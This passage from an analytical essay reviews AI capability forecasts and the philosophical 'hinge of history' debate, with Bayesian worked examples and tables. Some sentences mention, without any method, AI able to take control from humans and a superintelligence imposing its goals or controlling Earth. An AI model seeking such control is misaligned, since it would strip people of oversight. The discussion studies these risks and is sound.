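These misses aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, which made forecasts of many measures too low at once. He notes that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead turn out too high.

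### Whether the same errors affect forecasts of social impact

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have not erred in the same direction as forecasts of its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and they were right.

People have sometimes expected too much social change. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then AI agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological versions, and neither happened as he predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario he later wrote with others, has been roughly right about technology but wrongly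 forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo concludes that people can extrapolate trends in AI abilities but have no similar method for politics or culture.

One forecaster's scenarios are a small sample, but the reasoning is sound. If experts underestimate AI's abilities, their ratings for 2040 should be somewhat higher, because businesses will have more time to adopt abilities that arrive earlier. But the ratings should not rise in proportion, because the history of electricity shows that adoption is limited by more than what a technology can do.

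The errors matter most for level 10, because AI that could take control from humans would not have to wait for companies to reorganise. Its arrival depends more on the abilities that forecasters have underestimated. Wave 8 also closed four months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem, so participants might give higher ratings today.

### When AI might match human experts

In Wave 8, LEAP participants also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The researchers defined it as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians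 gives a rough overall chance by then:

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

That helps explain the low probability of level 10, since most experts don't expect AI of this kind to exist by 2040. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, expects it much sooner. Its forecasts come from a few researchers rather than a polled panel. They extrapolate measured trends, then adjust for what they think their model leaves out. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

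One milestone they use is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to predict it. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the milestone would come when it made them 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the extra speed, meaning the part above normal, was doubling every five months:

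(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19 times the present extra speed

log₂19 × 5 months = about 21 months, or May 2028

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. After weighing several methods, the three researchers gave these overall forecasts:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
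| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and most of their evidence, yet their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart.

Their forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

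All the forecasters in the group now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that even the Automated Coder would not arrive until 2030 or later.

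The forecast moved by years within three months, mainly because of one report, so it could easily move back. METR's own range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. The AI 2027 group's past record is better than most, but its forecasts have tended to be too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by August the group put the figure at 70–90%. The LEAP panel, by contrast, has mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. The truth may well lie between 2027 and 2050, but that range is too wide to settle how AI will rank in 2040.

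Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates should give level 10 a probability much higher than 11%, because superhuman researchers would have more than 12 years to change the world before 2040. thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards. The LEAP experts thought level 9 more than twice as likely as level 10. That makes sense if they expect AI to reach level 9 only shortly before 2040, or expect something to stop it there.

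## Whether we should expect to live at the most important time in history

Growth forecasts and rankings of technologies concern how large AI's effects will be. They can't show that AI is unique, because that depends on future transitions as well as past ones. Philosophers have instead asked how likely any generation is to live at the most important time in history, before considering what is special about its technology.

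The "hinge of history" debate takes its name from a phrase used by Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote about what we owe to future generations. In statements that MacAskill collects, Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He explained that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. By 2015 he was suggesting that this might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, since there may be no other intelligent life in it.

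Parfit asserted in his books that we live at the most important time in history, but he didn't argue for it. He was also talking about centuries, while people who make similar claims about AI usually mean the next few decades.

### The time of perils and value lock-in

Two views of history could support Parfit's claim. The astronomer Carl Sagan called one of them the time of perils. He imagined a civilisation that discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and either learns to limit that power or perishes. On this view, humanity entered its time of perils when it built nuclear weapons, and engineered diseases may soon add to the danger. Proponents of this view expect the danger to pass within a few centuries, once people have grown wiser or settled other planets.

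The other view is value lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that people will soon invent a technology that lets those alive at the time fix their values for the rest of history. The usual candidate is superintelligence, which could become powerful enough to impose its own goals or those of the people who control it. Bostrom wrote that dealing with superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face".

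AI would be more clearly unique on the lock-in view, because a complete lock-in can happen only once. On the time-of-perils view, AI could be one of several dangerous technologies.

High stakes alone don't establish either view. MacAskill points out that a later period may matter more if the risk of extinction is even higher then. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If nobody can reduce the risk, the period is pivotal but not influential.

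### MacAskill's base-rate argument

MacAskill restates Parfit's claim as the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He suggests taking "the very most influential" to mean the top million. He asks whether this is true because the answer affects whether people who care most about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors to spend. Money that earns 5% a year in real terms grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they should spend now only if the present offers exceptional opportunities.

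To set a prior, he uses a rule called the self-sampling assumption. Before considering any specific evidence, people should reason as if they were a random member of everybody who ever lives. By this rule, the chance that a given person in Scotland is among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is:

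1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

He cautiously estimates that if people settle even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people are still to come, which makes the chance 1 in a million trillion.

Evidence can overcome a low prior if it is strong enough. A Bayes factor measures its strength, as the number of times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the odds afterwards, but his figures use the standard meaning.) A probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, so to make the claim 10% likely, the Bayes factor would have to be:

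(1 ÷ 9) × 100 million = about 11 million

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the time of perils and for lock-in are informal and about the future, and he doesn't see how they could be 3 million times as strong as the evidence from such a trial.

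Enormous Bayes factors are common. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up sees an order that had about a 1 in 10^68 chance of occurring, and rightly believes it. MacAskill accepts this, but argues that living at the hinge of history is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the last ace. The best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. A jumbled order doesn't raise this suspicion, because no other explanation makes that particular order likely. Similarly, if people conclude that they are among the most influential who will ever live, an obvious alternative explanation is that they have reasoned badly.

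People have often mistakenly believed that they lived at the most important time in history. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states and told him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." Qin did unify China soon afterwards, so Li Si was right that the moment mattered, but it is hard to believe that it mattered more than any other.

MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, estimates how common such false alarms are. He supposes that people in only one of the last hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the most influential time. He thinks this is conservative, given the beginnings of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. The Bayes factor for such evidence is then at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to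 only 1 in a million.

Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust a general feeling that the present is special, but a weaker reason to dismiss specific evidence. Nobody during the Reformation could point to machines doing part of the research needed to build better machines, so we can't learn from past false alarms how often that evidence would mislead people.

### Mogensen's correction to the prior

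Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might not survive, while MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and settle the stars. Mogensen (2022) observes in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that if we knew MacAskill's version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be at all urgent.

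His solution is to assume only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, meaning the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to average 1/*N* over the possibilities:

Pr(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

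The calculation averages 1/*N*. Dividing 1 by the average *N* instead can give a vastly smaller number. Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. To complete his example, the table assigns the other 90% to MacAskill's figure of a trillion trillion people.

| | This generation is the last | Humanity settles the stars | Weighted average |
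|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 90% | |
| *N* (millions of people) | 7,700 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^17 |
| 1/*N* | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 10^−18 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |

The long future determines nearly all of the average *N*, while the short one determines nearly all of the average 1/*N*. The correct prior is therefore:

0.10 ÷ 7,700 = 1 in 77,000

This prior is about 13 trillion times as high as 1 in a million trillion, but only about 1,300 times as high as MacAskill's more cautious figure of 1 in 100 million. It lowers the Bayes factor needed to reach a probability of 1 in 10 to about 8,600, which is still far above the threshold for "decisive" evidence.

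The result also depends on whether *N* counts generations or millions of people. If it counts generations, a 10% chance that this generation is the last gives it at least a 10% chance of being the most influential from now on, because a last generation has no successors. This is much closer to Parfit's claim, which was about centuries rather than individuals. But it doesn't show that anyone in this generation could prevent extinction.

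MacAskill had partly dealt with this problem in a March 2020 correction to his 2019 post, which limited his argument to the combined claim that we live at the hinge and have an enormous future ahead. People who believe in the time of perils expect this combined claim to be true if humanity acts wisely, so they have to give it a substantial probability now. Mogensen's correction doesn't make it any more likely. In the table, the future among the stars contributes less than 10^−18 to the prior.

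Mogensen shows that the self-sampling assumption gives us no reason to dismiss the danger of extinction. But anyone who thinks that we will probably survive, and that a vast future depends on what we do now, believes something the assumption makes almost impossible, so they need either extraordinary evidence or a different prior.

### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord proposed a different prior in a comment on MacAskill's post. He argued that the probability should decline over time, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out later ones. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something could have happened in each of *n* periods but hasn't, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century would be about 1 in 2,000.

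Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years, since people make history. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance that we live at the most important time to around 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant of the rule. Moderate evidence could push it above 10%.

MacAskill replied that the rule has absurd consequences elsewhere. The first human would have had to assume a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, the first civilisations or the Industrial Revolution. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones, and being strong is not such an event. He himself added that the rule, counted in centuries, would have given only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event had not happened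 by now, which he conceded was a problem.

Another reader tested MacAskill's prior against history, arguing that the same kind of reasoning would have greatly underestimated the chance that humanity would reach the Moon within its first million years, or that farming would lead to the modern world within 10,000. MacAskill wasn't persuaded, because we don't know how important these events are compared with future ones. His reply is fair if the question is whether one time is uniquely important, but the examples suggest that a prior spread evenly over the whole future is a poor guide to when large changes happen.

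### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. He expects this to continue. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium. This person would also have accepted slavery and torture, and could not have known how long humanity might last. MacAskill argues that such a person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it.

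The difference is smaller if we compare ourselves with people in 1970, when scientists had not yet thought of nuclear winter and philosophers had hardly begun to study the ethics of creating future people. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will probably see similar gaps in ours, which would mean that the most influential people are yet to come.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's comparison implies that we are the most influential people so far, which MacAskill should doubt given the self-sampling assumption. Mogensen also finds it strange to think that influence grows over time, since people in the past shaped everything we can do now.

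MacAskill can avoid this last difficulty only by distinguishing direct spending, which counts towards influence, from investment, which doesn't. Mogensen argues that MacAskill never draws the line clearly. Recruiting more altruists counts as investment, but founding a religion that spreads good values apparently counts as direct spending. If investment is defined, as would be natural, as using resources for the sake of the distant future, then nearly everything MacAskill's readers do would be investment, because they care mostly about the distant future.

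Mogensen's best objection is that the trend MacAskill describes, in which direct spending does more good over time, doesn't show that people should wait. Suppose that spending a unit of resources directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that investing it did the same amount of good at both times. Influence has risen a hundredfold, but there is still no reason to prefer investing. To advise people to wait, MacAskill would have to show that investing now does more good than spending now.

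A further problem is that if AI leads to a lock-in this century, people in the future will gain their better knowledge too late to use it on important decisions. MacAskill accounts for the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in elsewhere in his reasoning, so we can't use his induction to judge whether that risk is small.

### deBoer's years and Alexander's inventions

Freddie deBoer made a simpler version of the argument popular. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, supposes that they will last another 50,000. He asks how likely it is that the most important period in those 300,000 years overlaps with a lifespan of 100 years, as he takes Harari to believe it will:

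100 ÷ 300,000 = 0.033%

He mistakenly gives the answer as 0.33%, which makes his case look ten times weaker than it is. He compares his principle to the Copernican principle in astronomy, according to which people on Earth do not occupy a special place in the universe. He allows that we might live at a special time, but calls this "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had listed among the offenders, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He noted the slip but objected mainly to the assumption that every period is equally likely to be important. He argued that this works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century. To estimate the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now, we should count people rather than years, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive today.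 New technologies cluster in periods when the economy and knowledge grow quickly, so nuclear weapons were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century after 184,500 BC.

Alexander therefore measures time by economic growth. World output has tripled during deBoer's life, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms has occurred in his lifetime. But doubling a small economy can matter as much as doubling a large one, so Alexander prefers logarithms, which give every doubling equal weight. On that measure, he puts the share at about 20%. Productivity data suggest 15%, which he adopts as the chance that the greatest technological advance so far happened during deBoer's life. Since there have been two revolutions on the scale of farming and industry, he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another in one lifetime.

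The 20% depends heavily on when we start counting. The share is:

ln 3 ÷ ln($120 trillion ÷ output at the start)

The table applies this formula to four starting dates. Output in 1850 and 1900 is Muehlhauser's figure for output per person multiplied by world population, which was about 1.2 and 1.6 billion respectively. The figure for 10,000 BC comes from Roodman's data, and the figure for the earliest date assumes the nine doublings that Hanson counts for the foraging era. All four figures are rough and allow for prices about doubling since 1990.

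| Counting from | World output then | Share of log growth in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | $2.2 trillion | 27% |
| 1850 | $0.7 trillion | 21% |
| 10,000 BC | $3.2 billion | 10% |
| Two million years ago | $6 million | 7% |

Alexander's 20% fits a count that starts somewhat before 1850, when output was about $0.5 trillion. But that count leaves out the Agricultural Revolution and part of the Industrial Revolution, so he can't also assume that it contains two great revolutions. Starting in 10,000 BC includes both and gives about a 21% chance of a third in one lifetime. Starting two million years ago gives about 13%, or about 20% if the control of fire also counts as a revolution.

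All these figures are far above 0.033%, so Alexander is right that deBoer's calculation is a poor guide to new technologies. But Alexander's own method assumes that great changes are spread evenly over economic growth, and two or three examples can't show whether that is true. It also assumes that the economy will grow about as much in the next lifetime as it did in the last. If growth slows, as deBoer thinks it already has, the chance of a great change in that lifetime is lower.

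Alexander's estimate also concerns a weaker claim than Parfit's, because a third revolution comparable to the agricultural and industrial ones would be very large but still one of a series.

### MacAskill's change of mind

Even when he was most sceptical, MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given amount of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars. The economy is also growing far faster than it can keep growing over the next 10,000 years, as Karnofsky argued too. MacAskill considered this fast growth the strongest argument against his scepticism. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is a 10% chance that it falls within the roughly 10,000 years that could contain our own fast growth. Spread evenly over those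 hundred centuries, this comes to 0.1% per century.

In the 2019 post he estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance that this is the most influential century, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". His prior at the time was 1 in 100,000, so a few general facts about our era had already raised his estimate at least a hundredfold. But those facts could not distinguish this century from the next one or the one after that.

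In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that he had changed his mind. Someone taking the "outside view" starts from how rarely crucial moments occur and expects broad trends to continue. Someone taking the "inside view" starts from how a particular process works, even if that implies those trends will break. He had been informally checking which made better predictions, and found that the inside view, at least among certain people he knew, "just has consistently had the right answer". His examples were the spread of Covid in early 2020, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

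He also thought the evidence about AI had improved. "We are just in this radically different position epistemically compared to 2017," he said, because models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented how quickly computing power and algorithms were improving. (He gave 2017 as the date of his sceptical article, though he posted it in 2019.)

His last reason was that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If more investment speeds up progress, these years should bring unusually large advances.

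The argument from investment is the most important of these because it fills the gap in his earlier reasoning. Fast growth in general could continue for centuries, but a rapid rise in AI's share of the economy has to end within a decade or two. That is about as long as the period that people who compare AI to fire have in mind. However, the argument shows only that this period is special for AI, not that AI will matter more than everything that comes later.

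The track record is weaker evidence. MacAskill chose the examples afterwards, kept no formal score, and acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his present views. Since then, superforecasters have badly underestimated AI's abilities, which supports him, although they were right to expect little effect on output and jobs so far. The record weakens his "fishiness" argument, which relied on people being bad at this kind of reasoning, but it can't provide a Bayes factor of 10 million. If he now thinks we may well live at the hinge of history, he must also have moved away from the prior that required such a large one.

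His new position also doesn't depend on a single decisive moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade, which would bring many hard-to-reverse decisions. The period could be exceptionally important even if no single decision settled the whole future.

### Whether the danger will pass

The time of perils view requires the danger to end, and David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect that. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

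*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century's worth of value, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger now, but the future it protects is worth less because later centuries are also riskier. A very high risk is therefore not enough by itself to show that the present matters enormously.

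They can if the risk will soon fall. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries of human life, for reducing this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

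The stakes are very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is tiny. Thorstad illustrates this by comparing a weekend with a 20% chance of dying each day to a whole year of such days. It makes sense to put great effort into surviving the weekend, but someone facing the year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would reduce risk so much. Even uniting the world under one government would not be enough, because that government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population. India and China each have more than 15%.

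Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has modelled economic growth and extinction risk, argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on reducing pollution. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction think it comes from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also direct them towards it.

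Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

These criticisms show that the case for a short time of perils is weak, but they don't rule one out. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table would still value the reduction in risk at 16 centuries or more. Advanced AI might also end the perils itself, by giving a single authority the power to control every other danger. Thorstad leaves this argument out because it raises too many other questions. A civilisation under such an authority would be close to a lock-in, so for AI the two views can't be fully separated. AI could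 be both the greatest danger and the reason the danger ends, which would make the period of its development unusually important.

### What a prior can settle

A prior determines how much evidence a claim needs. The table shows the Bayes factor that would make each claim as likely as not, and how likely each would be after "decisive" evidence with a factor of 100.

| Claim and source of the prior | Prior | Factor needed for 50% | Probability after a factor of 100 |
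|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| The same, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | 77,000 | 0.13% |
| The most important period falls within a given lifetime (deBoer, corrected) | 0.033% | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| A decisive event happens this century (Ord) | 5% | 19 | 84% |
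| A third great revolution happens in one lifetime (Alexander) | 30% | 2.3 | 98% |

The same evidence leaves one claim almost certain and another almost impossible. This is partly because the authors count different things, such as years, people or doublings of the economy, and there is no rule for choosing between them. But they are also making different claims. The claim that AI will be a third great revolution is about size and needs only modest evidence, while MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is about uniqueness among everyone who will ever live and needs an enormous amount. People who have good reasons to expect that AI will rival industry often treat those reasons as support for the uniqueness claim as well, and starting from a low prior is a good way to avoid this.

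A prior can't replace the evidence. Alexander calls priors "easy-come, easy-go". A person had only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that estimate immediately. Similarly, if the question is whether AI will cause a large change soon, measurements of what AI can do should outweigh an argument about the average century.

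Rapid progress in AI is weak evidence that the transition to AI will be unique, because we would be about equally likely to see it whether AI is the last great transition or only the third of ten. Evidence about lock-in would help more, such as whether institutions run by AI could keep the same goals for thousands of years, but there is very little of it at present.

Whether we live at the most important time in history may not matter much for most decisions. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assess six definitions of the hinge and add one of their own. They find that none meets all their criteria, which include usefulness for making decisions, and argue that strong action against present dangers doesn't require the present to be the most critical time in history. A government deciding how to regulate AI needs to know how large the risks are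 and what would reduce them. Whether a later century will matter more is mainly relevant to people who could leave their money to be spent then.
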